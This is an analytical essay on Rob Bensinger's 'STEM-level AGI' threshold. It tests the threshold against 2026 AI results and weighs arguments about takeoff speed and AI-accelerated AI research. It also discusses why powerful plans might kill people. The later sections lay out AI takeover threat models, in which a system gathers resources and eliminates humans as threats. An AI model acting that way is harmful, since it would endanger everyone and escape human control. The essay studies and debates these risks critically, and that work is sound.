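# Rob Bensinger's STEM-level AGI threshold and the argument that it leads to catastrophe

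## What is STEM-level AGI, and have AI systems reached it?

STEM-level AGI is a threshold that Rob Bensinger named in April 2023. An AI reaches it, roughly speaking, when it can reason about the hard sciences as well as human scientists can. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) Bensinger works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches the dangers of AI smarter than humans. He joined in 2013, according to MIRI's staff page. He speaks for himself in his posts, though he writes on his profile at the forum LessWrong that he and MIRI "agree about an awful lot".

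Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with something like the breadth of human thought, unlike a program that does one thing well. People disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, or at least not pursue anything catastrophic.

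Bensinger uses the threshold to argue that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone. Once developers can build it, he says, they will soon have systems that are far better at science than any human and, as a result, powerful enough to take control of the future. He thinks humanity is not on track to learn how to give such systems the goals people intend. A system with other goals would tend to gather resources and remove threats, including humans, because those steps help with almost any goal.

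Bensinger gave ten reasons for expecting catastrophe in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which MIRI put on its website in April 2023 (the April post). The philosopher David Chalmers then asked for a canonical version with explicit premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger replied in May with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (the May post), which has five premises. He warned Chalmers that people reach the view by adjusting their probabilities in response to many separate observations, not by a crisp deduction. Both posts start from STEM-level AGI, so anyone who wants to compare the argument with events has to know what would count as a STEM-level AGI.

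### Why "AGI" would not do

OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 a month before the April post, and Bensinger granted that it might already be an AGI on some definitions. If the term covers a chatbot that people were already using to draft emails, then the prediction that AGI will kill everyone is either false or about a different kind of system.

The word has not become any clearer since. Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, writes that definitions differ on whether AI has to match humans or exceed them, whether physical tasks count, and whether the important thing is economically valuable work or learning as efficiently as a person. These differences matter because AI progress is uneven, so AI can meet one definition years before another. If it improved evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it would meet them all at about the same time. In 2023, Google DeepMind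 researchers tried to get around the problem with a scale of six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and a separate distinction between narrow and general systems. Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, reports that they graded systems by what they can demonstrably do.

Bensinger instead defines general intelligence as one ability, whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected anybody for being good at either. The essay *General intelligence* illustrates this with animals that build. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers have an instinct for building dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Chimpanzees can't do this, though their brains are not so different from ours.

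In the April post, Bensinger contrasts this ability with that of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo considers only sequences of board positions. The physical world is too complicated to simulate in full, so a system reasoning about it has to choose how much detail to model and which few of the countless possible questions to work on. Bensinger singles out science because he thinks most of the power of general intelligence lies there, and because each science helps with the others, so being able to do all of them is worth much more than the sum of the separate abilities.

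### Where Bensinger draws the line

His main definition, given in the May post, is AI with the "basic mental machinery" for reasoning about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. An AI could have this machinery without knowing the sciences. Like many intelligent people, it might be unable to solve physics problems because it had never studied physics, but it could learn to.

Nobody knows what this "basic mental machinery" consists of, and Bensinger acknowledged that the phrase is vague and that "STEM-level AGI" has no formal definition. Someone could argue that GPT-4 already had the machinery and was like the mathematician John von Neumann as a very young child, who couldn't yet do science but whose brain would predictably grow into one that could. Bensinger disagreed about GPT-4 and didn't find the comparison illuminating, but he admitted that there may be no sharp line between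 having the machinery and having something that will develop into it.

So he offered a substitute that people could check from the outside: AI technology that performs as well as smart humans across all the work scientists do in one hard science. One field is enough because he strongly expects a system that good to generalize to the other sciences and to anything else humans can reason about.

Bensinger first presented this second definition as a sign of STEM-level AGI. In the April post, he listed it as one of two things he expected humans to automate only after building STEM-level AGI, if ever. The other was open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating room. He suspected that a narrow system could do either one in principle, but thought that in practice developers would find a general reasoner first. An AI heart surgeon would therefore be a sign that STEM-level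 AGI had arrived, but the lack of one is little evidence that it hasn't, since a system could have the reasoning ability without the physical skill.

One commenter on the May post called "STEM-level" a type error, because STEM is a domain, and a level within it could be high school, a PhD, or all of humanity working at a hundred times its normal speed. Bensinger answered with a third definition. A STEM-level AGI is at least as scientifically productive as a human scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a field that requires a good understanding of the physical world. It can design experiments and new technology, operate equipment, and come up with ideas that turn out to be true and important. It doesn't have to be of Nobel Prize standard, and humans may still do some things better, but it has to be "fully doing science".

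Another commenter asked whether the comparison was with all humans together or with one human and, if one, at what percentile. The commenter also asked what the basic machinery was, whether robotic abilities counted, and whether humans were STEM-level. Bensinger answered candidly, but his answers don't all support the same reading of the threshold.

Bensinger wasn't sure which percentile to use, but suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with STEM PhDs. He guessed that people with these PhDs are around the top 1% of Americans in STEM ability, which would put the bar at about one American in two thousand. On robotics, he wanted to include the ability to run experiments and use physical tools. He said he didn't know about the machinery, but he believed that GPT-4 lacked some of what top scientists use, based on an overall impression of how different their outputs were.

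He also suggested a test based on whether a system would eventually build a superintelligence, given enough time, data and infrastructure. He would mostly be happy to call an AI system STEM-level if it passed. Top human scientists would pass, but a million chimpanzees would fail even with billions of years, unless they evolved different minds. He didn't offer this as a strict definition, since a system might be STEM-level without passing, and some narrow and rather stupid process for improving learning programs might conceivably pass without being STEM-level.

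At least some humans are STEM-level by definition, and Bensinger tends to think that people in general are. Top scientists aren't a separate species, so they can hardly have been born with complicated mental machinery that most people lack. This is reasonable biology, but it leaves a very wide gap between his formulations, since an ordinary person passes a test based on mental machinery while nearly everybody fails one based on the top 5% of PhDs. These formulations fall on opposite sides of a disagreement that also runs through the comments on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. One reader there argues that a definition which *includes* most humans is the bad one, because most humans can't do the things that make humanity interesting or an AI dangerous.

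The commenter also asked why a STEM-level machine would transform the world overnight when STEM-level humans have not. Bensinger conceded that the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't. For example, they couldn't carry out a "pivotal act", his term for a use of AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his argument, the danger comes from the much stronger systems he expects to follow within a few years. Crossing the threshold is therefore not supposed to be the catastrophe, and a system could cross it without anybody noticing much.

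### Scientists or educated adults

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes another approach to setting a usable threshold, defining AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from test results. It then scores AI systems in each domain using tests adapted from those designed for people. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 57%, according to *A bad definition of AGI*, a LessWrong post that calls the framework "very broken", in part because it relies on theory made for humans.

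The Hendrycks score measures something different from "basic mental machinery", though a percentage is easier to work with. Most well-educated adults never add anything to the sciences, so a system could score 100% and fall well short of Bensinger's productive scientist. Conversely, a system with a poor memory by human standards would lose points in that domain even if it were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Since Bensinger worries about what new science makes possible, he would want to know about the second kind of system, which the Hendrycks score could miss.

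In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the evidence clearly shows it does. Philosophers discussing the article at Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that language models lack autonomy, since they form no goals of their own and act only when given a task. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately and only when asked, would still be intelligent. That seems right for Bensinger's definition in terms of mental machinery, which an oracle could have in full. It is less convincing for his other formulations, because deciding what to work on is a large part of a scientist's job.

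### The systems of late 2026

The evidence from mathematics is very strong. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup without an outside force, again with heavy help from AI. Terence Tao (November 2026) described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP,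 an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. They prove that polynomially many additions and multiplications are not enough to compute the permanent of a matrix, although they are enough for its determinant. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) wrote about both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Under the machinery definition, this probably means that AI systems have reached the threshold in mathematical reasoning. Bensinger concluded that GPT-4 lacked the machinery because in 2023 it could do very little novel scientific work. If we can infer from a system's outputs that it lacks the machinery, we must also be willing to infer from better outputs that it has it. In the April post, Bensinger also quotes a 2021 comment by Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, that really good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". By that standard,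 AI systems are either very close to the threshold or already past it.

Soares may have been wrong about this. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a system try millions of times and reward what works. Most scientific work can't be checked as quickly. AI may well have become superb at the part of STEM where results are quick to check while remaining mediocre elsewhere. If so, theorem proving is weaker evidence of general ability than it seemed in 2021.

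The single-field definition gives a less certain answer, even with mathematics as the field. Whether mathematics counts as a hard science is debatable, and Bensinger's productive-scientist version specifies the physical world, which would rule it out. Besides proving things, mathematicians choose problems, make conjectures, and build theories that guide further research. Humans posed all the problems above, decades ago or more. The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes also matters here. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge; OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an enormous and difficult proof along a route that people had pointed out. That would still be extraordinary, but it would leave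 open whether they can do all of a mathematician's job.

Biology is a better test of the productive-scientist version, but there is much less evidence of AI success there. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, as CNN (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says that it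 does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to The New York Times (September 2026), *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Even by Anthropic's account, the agents searched existing data, whereas working out what an unknown enzyme does usually takes experiments.

OpenAI's result of 24 November goes further because it involved laboratory tests. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI (November 2026) showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task researchers usually give to specialized biology models. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets tested. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News (November 2026), *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Specialized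 models had helped supply sequences and choose the candidates. The result is good evidence that the ability isn't confined to mathematics, which strengthens the case under the machinery definition. But design is one stage of the work, and Bensinger explicitly included operating the equipment.

Bensinger also wanted the AI to match productive scientists in real conditions, where things go wrong in ways no benchmark anticipates. 80,000 Hours, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), reviewed the year's evidence up to August and found it less decisive than it first looked. According to the episode summary, AI was still weak at complex, messy, real-world tasks, and the best attempts to measure this weakness were small, unusual experiments, such as a real café and a real shop under AI managers that had to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The autumn's proofs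 don't change that finding, since proving a theorem is among the cleanest of tasks. By the productive-scientist standard, AI has most likely not reached STEM-level AGI as of the end of 2026, and no AI is working as a heart surgeon in an ordinary hospital either.

The 5%-of-PhDs bar is hard to apply. Very few people with doctorates could have proved VP ≠ VNP, but nearly all of those with laboratory training could run an experiment from start to finish better than GPT-6.2 can. A percentile requires a single scale, and these systems are far above the bar on some tasks and below it on others. Toner describes this unevenness, and it affects even "STEM-level AGI", a term Bensinger coined to avoid the vagueness of "AGI".

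No one can run an experiment to test whether today's systems could eventually build a superintelligence. Bensinger grants the system its infrastructure and as much time as it needs, so clumsiness with equipment matters less here, and a yes looks more plausible than it does for the productive scientist. Good evidence would be AI systems sustaining a research program for years, choosing their own next steps and recovering from their own mistakes. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for only 88 hours, on a question someone had given them.

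Bensinger explicitly judged GPT-4 in 2023. None of the recent posts at the top of his profile is about whether later systems have reached STEM-level AGI. MIRI's 2025 introduction to the extinction risk warns about what will happen "if researchers build superintelligent AI", but superintelligence is a much higher threshold than STEM-level AGI.

In the May post, Bensinger dates the invention of STEM-level AGI to the moment a developer first correctly recognizes that it could build a working system within a year. He calls any such system "early" if it appears in the five years after that moment, and he thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within those five years. Under the machinery definition, the five years have probably begun. They may also have begun under the productive-scientist version, if some laboratory is right to think it could have such a system by the end of 2027. Either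 way, the fact that everyone is still alive in December 2026 is not much evidence against his prediction.

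## Would an AI that matches human scientists soon leave them far behind?

An AI only as good as a human scientist is about as dangerous as a human scientist. Bensinger's argument therefore depends on AI continuing to improve quickly after it matches human scientists, before people have learned to control it. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI "takeoff". In the first of the ten reasons in the April post, Bensinger predicts that STEM-level AGI will vastly outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)".

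### Why human level would be a strange place to stop

Bensinger's case starts with the weaknesses of the brain. Biases distort scientific reasoning, and scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. Working memory is so small that most people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures at once and notice connections that no human would. Evolution did little to prepare the brain for science, beyond giving people traits like the ability to tell four objects from five at a glance. It would be odd if a brain with this history were close to the limit of what thinking can achieve.

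AI developers, on the other hand, can aim directly at scientific ability, and they can give a program more computing power, which nobody can do for a brain. Training a system also takes far more computing power than running it, so even if an AI were only as good as one scientist, a developer with enough computing power to train it could run many copies as soon as training ended. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours worked a total of 880,000 hours if all of them ran throughout, about as much as 440 people working full-time for a year.

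Bensinger cites the board game Go as a precedent. He quotes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which says that within a year AI went from being unable to win a match against the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the best. He admits that the example isn't representative. The rise also looks less sudden if you count the decades before that year, when programs played Go badly. Chess programs took decades to go from amateur level to world champion.

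Go also suits machines unusually well, because a program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won each one. Mathematics has a similar advantage, which laboratory science lacks, because software can check proofs. Progress in mathematics has been nearly as fast as in Go. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025, and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months later.

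Bensinger also argues that the prediction that AI will overtake scientists is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough to make it true. An AI might pull ahead through speed, mathematical ability, more hardware, or skill at improving hardware. The prediction that AI will stay level is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all hold. AI's abilities must land in a narrow range and remain there long enough for humanity to adapt, with none of these advantages making much difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four advantages independently has an even chance of being enough. The chance that at least one is enough is then 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

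The four advantages may well not be independent, though. A shortage of chips or a long wait for experimental results could weaken all of them at once, in which case adding more advantages to the list would barely raise the probability.

The unevenness of current systems gives Bensinger some support. They already work much faster than people and prove theorems that people couldn't, but they are worse than a competent technician at the laboratory bench. If developers fix the last serious weakness, the resulting system will match people there and far exceed them elsewhere, so AI may never spend long at "human level". But people will also see the superhuman abilities arrive one at a time over several years, which is much less sudden than "immediately" suggests.

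### A high ceiling and a fast climb

One reader of the MIRI post pointed out that almost all of Bensinger's points show that the upper limit on intelligence is high, but his claim is about how quickly AI will approach that limit. Physics allows buildings far taller than any on Earth, but nobody expects skyscrapers to jump from about 500 metres to 50,000. A new material might make that possible, but the argument would then need the extra assumption that such a material will be found.

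This seems right about most of the list. Human biases and poor working memory are evidence of how far AI could surpass us, not how quickly. Only the points about engineering and computing power bear on speed. The reader thought a better argument would start from the inputs to AI progress. If the world's supply of computing power grew a hundredfold every year, AI might improve each year by as much as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the most likely cause of such growth would be AI speeding up the whole economy, which is different from one system racing ahead of everybody else.

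Someone else worried that improvements might become so much harder with each step that an AI would get stuck at, say, 248% of human intelligence. This could happen, but an AI at that level would already have left human scientists behind.

A commenter whom Bensinger addresses as Ryan shared his concern about AI but thought many of his arguments for a fast takeoff were "sloppy or directly wrong". Ryan expected steady though very fast progress, because a broad ability is made up of many narrower ones and sudden jumps in some of them tend to average out. General systems should therefore improve more smoothly than a Go program. Ryan thought GPT-4 was already in or near the human range, comparable in science to a rather dim and inflexible person with internet access, and that AI might pass through the rest of the range over a few years. Ryan put the probability of an AI takeover at about 35% and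 that of a sudden takeoff at about 5%, which Ryan thought was still enough to justify a huge response from society.

Bensinger replied that he hadn't meant that humanity would definitely get less than twelve months with STEM-level systems. His thesis was more like "we won't have decades". If AI exceeded the human range in STEM four years later, he would call that "very soon". This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the one in the post, and most of Ryan's disagreement is with the stronger version.

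Bensinger also thought that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting a gradual takeoff, didn't expect much time between human-level science and superintelligence. Bensinger understood him to be betting that human-level science itself was decades away. Ryan thought Christiano's dates were earlier, with a median of 20 years until something on the scale of a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) and about a 15% chance of it within seven years.

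So far, events fit Ryan's expectations best. AI went from GPT-4 to proving famous theorems extremely fast, in about three and a half years, but it did so through many intermediate models, with no single leap. Anyone who expected decades between GPT-4 and human-level science is probably wrong.

### AI research done by AI

The idea that AI will speed up AI research could be the extra assumption needed to answer the skyscraper objection. Better AI would be better at AI research, which would lead to still better AI, so progress would accelerate. In 2023 this was mostly speculation, but there is now some evidence for it.

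METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks how long a task AI can finish alone, measured by the time the task takes a person. The figure was about four minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that it was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, near the top of what METR could measure. That is a 240-fold increase in about two years.

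Anthropic also tested research judgment by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the measure is sound, Claude was improving quickly at a skill that proof-checking doesn't reward, though five months is a short time to project a trend from.

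In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (reported in Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The increase is striking, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work under supervision falls short of running a research program.

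The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The factor dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

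It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). People came up with those methods, so a doubled pace isn't enough to show that AI is improving itself. The case also depends heavily on the 80% figure, which METR regards as very uncertain.

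Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because AI research needs computing power as well as labour. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making labour five times faster would only double the overall pace. Anthropic had suggested that a doubling would take something like a fortyfold boost. If Redwood Research is closer, the feedback loop is considerably stronger than Anthropic thought, but still much weaker than you would expect from simply counting AI workers.

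Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve AI without human help, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. That is possible, but the trend would have to hold through the parts of research where AI is still weakest. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

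On balance, the 2026 evidence suggests Bensinger is probably right that going from human-level to vastly superhuman AI wouldn't take decades. It doesn't support a jump within days or weeks, since even doubling or tripling the pace would continue the fast, visible progress already under way.

### Experiments and equipment

Several critics said that intelligence is only one input to science. One wrote that if a centrifuge takes at least an hour, no amount of intelligence will make it take less. An AI might propose thousands of high-temperature superconductors, but someone still has to synthesize and test them.

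Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this could matter. In an invented example, a research project takes ten months, including two months of experiments that nobody can speed up. An AI that does everything else ten times as fast would finish in 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even an AI that thinks infinitely fast would have to wait two months for the experiments, so the speed-up can't exceed five. In general, if a fraction *f* of the original time is fixed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*), which can't exceed 1/*f*.

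Even a fivefold gain would fit fifty years of science into ten. The limit also assumes that the AI runs the same experiments people would. It might choose more informative ones, run many at once, or find that some are unnecessary.

Bensinger replied that an AI could learn a lot from existing data, for instance by reading published papers and drawing conclusions that humans missed. He accepted that waiting for experiments might slow an AI down, but expected this to delay disaster only by months. Another commenter supported him with the example of protein folding, where the data had been available for years before the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from it accurately. The objection is that people collect data for particular purposes, so existing data often can't test a new theory. Nobody knows how much undiscovered science the published record contains, so Bensinger's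 estimate of months seems overconfident.

The critics get some support from Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which is based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If AI makes hypotheses easy to generate but tests stay slow, untested ideas will pile up. This concern is about AI used by human scientists, however, and an AI that controlled its own laboratories might face a smaller backlog.

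But slow experiments mainly limit how fast an AI can produce science. They have less effect on how fast AI gets better at science, because experiments in AI research mostly run on computers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, computing power is the only limit on how fast AI improves itself in the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes. An AI could therefore become a far better biologist than any human even if its cell cultures grew no faster than anyone else's. Bensinger's argument also depends on the AI turning that ability into powerful new technology, and the critics' point about slow experiments is a stronger objection to that step.

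### Would a few years make a difference?

After Bensinger settled on "not decades", he and Ryan disagreed about how much a few years would help. Bensinger said that having 2.5 years with STEM-level AGI before any system could destroy the world would hardly change his estimate of doom, partly because people wouldn't know they had those years. They would have no idea where the line was between the most powerful safe system and the least powerful dangerous one. Six years started to seem like a significant gain to him, but he thought the technology would have spread further by then, so more developers would be competing at the end and each would have less time to spend on safety.

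Ryan thought these details mattered a great deal, particularly for alignment researchers deciding what to work on. A noticeable takeoff over a few years would let them do work that would be pointless if everything happened within a month.

Commenters had the same argument in 2025 under MIRI's introduction to the extinction risk. The introduction claimed that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon after. A critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, and true of Go only if "doing Go" meant beating a top professional. A defender conceded that the claim was hyperbolic and suggested saying instead that within "a handful of years" humans usually can't compete. The defender then asked whether three years of near-human AGI would change the conclusion.

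If vastly superhuman AI took several years longer to arrive than human-level AI, the world would already have experience with human-level systems. One critic said that this would make the question much more complicated and that, after working through the complications, takeover looked about three times less likely. Some commenters hoped to use the earlier systems for safety research, but a MIRI-aligned commenter saw no reason to expect AI to help safety research more than it helped the research that makes AI more powerful.

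Another defender compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, lessons from the harmless baby have to hold for an adult that could burn the city down, and nobody can safely test that in advance. The critic agreed that relying on such lessons would always carry some risk but saw no reason to assume that they would probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On the critic's view, anyone who claims that lessons from weaker AI won't apply to stronger AI has to say what will change when AI becomes able to take over, and why that change would defeat the precautions that had worked until then.

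The critic is right that a window of a few years should lower the estimate of doom, unless there is a specific reason to think people will waste it. How much it lowers the estimate depends partly on its length, and METR's findings are discouraging on that point. If AI keeps improving at twice its former rate, three years will bring as much progress as six used to, and people will have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

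## Why would plans for hard scientific tasks be dangerous to people?

An AI could be far better than any human at science and still harm nobody, so Bensinger needs to explain why such a system would act against people. In the April post, he argues that the danger is "in the task itself". He thinks many readers wrongly suppose that AI becomes dangerous by developing self-awareness or by turning into something murky called an "agent".

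### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger uses "plan" to mean any sequence of actions that pushes the world toward a hard-to-reach state. Thoughts and text count as actions, so a plan doesn't have to involve a robot. His usual example of such a state is a world with fast whole-brain emulation, where a detailed copy of a human brain runs as software at high speed.

Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to come up. You know only that carrying it out would produce fast whole-brain emulation. He says that if you pressed a button to carry it out, it would very probably kill everyone.

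Whole-brain emulation is so hard that a successful plan usually has to build up knowledge and technology that could also do many dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats along the way. Human bodies are resources, and so are the food, water, air and sunlight that people need. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival superintelligence with a different plan.

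This reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps. For example, more money helps with both curing a disease and winning an election. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known version, in his book *Superintelligence*, is about agents and their goals, but Bensinger applies the thesis to the plans themselves. In his view, most of the plans on the list would be lethal even if nobody hated humans or wanted anything at all. He accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not.

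### What it takes for lethal plans to dominate

The April post gives no formula for the weighting, but a toy calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a plan of n bits has weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves its chance of being drawn. Suppose every harmless plan is 1,000 bits long and every lethal plan is 1,020. Each lethal plan is then 2^20, or 1,048,576, times less likely to be drawn than each harmless one. The draw will probably be lethal only if lethal plans outnumber harmless ones by more than that factor. For a 99% chance of a lethal draw, there must be about 104 million lethal plans for every harmless one.

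Suppose a lethal plan is just a harmless plan with 20 bits of resource-grabbing added to the end. There are 2^20 ways to fill those bits, but even if every one were lethal, the lethal plans would only match the harmless ones in total weight. For lethal plans to dominate, harmless routes to emulation must be rare for some other reason.

One commenter on the April post asked for such a reason. If taking over the world makes success more certain, then many small variations of a takeover plan will also succeed, which raises the number of lethal plans. But a full takeover plan might also be much more complicated than a modest one, in which case the weighting would count against it. The commenter suspected that Bensinger was tacitly assuming an AI that tries to maximize its chance of success. An AI that searched through plans and took the first one that seemed good enough might choose differently,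 and only evidence about real systems could show which kind of plan it would choose.

The result reverses if the lethal plans are the short ones. Another commenter thought Bensinger was mostly right about random plans, because the shortest ones would amount to running a sketchy program on a computer cluster and following its output. The commenter expected that program to be an alien superintelligence that would take over the world, though not necessarily kill everyone. But the argument then looked circular, since random plans would be dangerous only because they build dangerous AI.

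Bensinger replied that this merely adds a step to the explanation, because most short plans that succeed at very hard tasks would still kill us, either directly or by building an AI that builds another AI. That is a fair answer if the only question is whether random plans are lethal. But he also wants to use the lethality of random plans to explain why AI is dangerous, and that explanation is circular unless it says why the AI at the end of the chain would kill people.

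He talked about action sequences instead of programs because people who imagine a dangerous program as a lion will think they are safe as long as it stays in its cage. A dangerous plan stays dangerous even when humans carry it out on an AI's recommendation. Another reader objected that humans have carried out countless plans without killing everyone, and that the builders of the atomic bomb first checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. On this view, reviews and checks keep science safe, and "pushbutton science" would be dangerous because it removes them. This is a good argument for keeping the checks, but they work only while the reviewers can understand what they are reviewing.

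### Random plans and human plans

Bensinger's third reason for expecting catastrophe is that machine learning, although it won't draw from a list of all possible plans, is on course to produce something closer to a random plan than to what "a civilization of human von Neumanns would produce". Developers run a powerful search for any system that performs well instead of writing its reasoning themselves, and the system they find may be nothing like a person.

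Bensinger thinks this holds even for systems that learn by imitating people, because a system could predict human writing very well without thinking like a human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. One commenter suggested asking a predictor how a human would do the task and then following that plan. Bensinger would then have to show that the plans an AI expects from humans tend to be lethal, and those are a very different set from all the plans that work.

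The fourth reason is that human restraint, according to Bensinger, comes from a lot of complicated machinery in the brain, so raising an AI like a child wouldn't be enough to instil it. Developers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail or invent some other kind that makes an AI safe. Either kind would have to limit the AI to a much narrower range of plans that are still powerful enough to be useful, and keep doing so on new scientific problems unlike anything in training.

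In a footnote, Bensinger concedes that neither random plans nor human plans approximate machine learning particularly well. He argues that people feel comfortable with ambitious plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that AI will eventually produce powerful plans that don't come from human brains.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, called Bensinger's intuition about training "wildly wrong" in a Twitter reply reproduced under the April post. Developers train neural networks mainly by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Pope said this process doesn't pick at random from all the networks with low error, and that the training data strongly shape what a network learns. He also doubted that a general intelligence could work on principles fundamentally different from the brain's. He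 argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, his longer reply to MIRI's co-founder, that AI systems differ mainly in their data.

Some commenters replied that training is random sampling with a bias toward certain kinds of network. One said that gradient descent gives results quite similar to randomly restarting a network until it does well. Pope answered that any learning process can be described this way, including a human's. He said that to reach a conclusion about doom, Bensinger would have to say what the bias is and how it differs from the bias in human learning.

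One commenter asked whether any difference in biases was enough. Pope thought not, because people's biases differ too, and people with split brains don't develop alien values. Another commenter proposed dropping randomness from the argument and saying instead that human plans have special features, due to biology and culture, that neural networks' plans will lack. This is a better version of Bensinger's claim. It makes the size of the difference the main issue, and Pope's point about human data is directly relevant to that.

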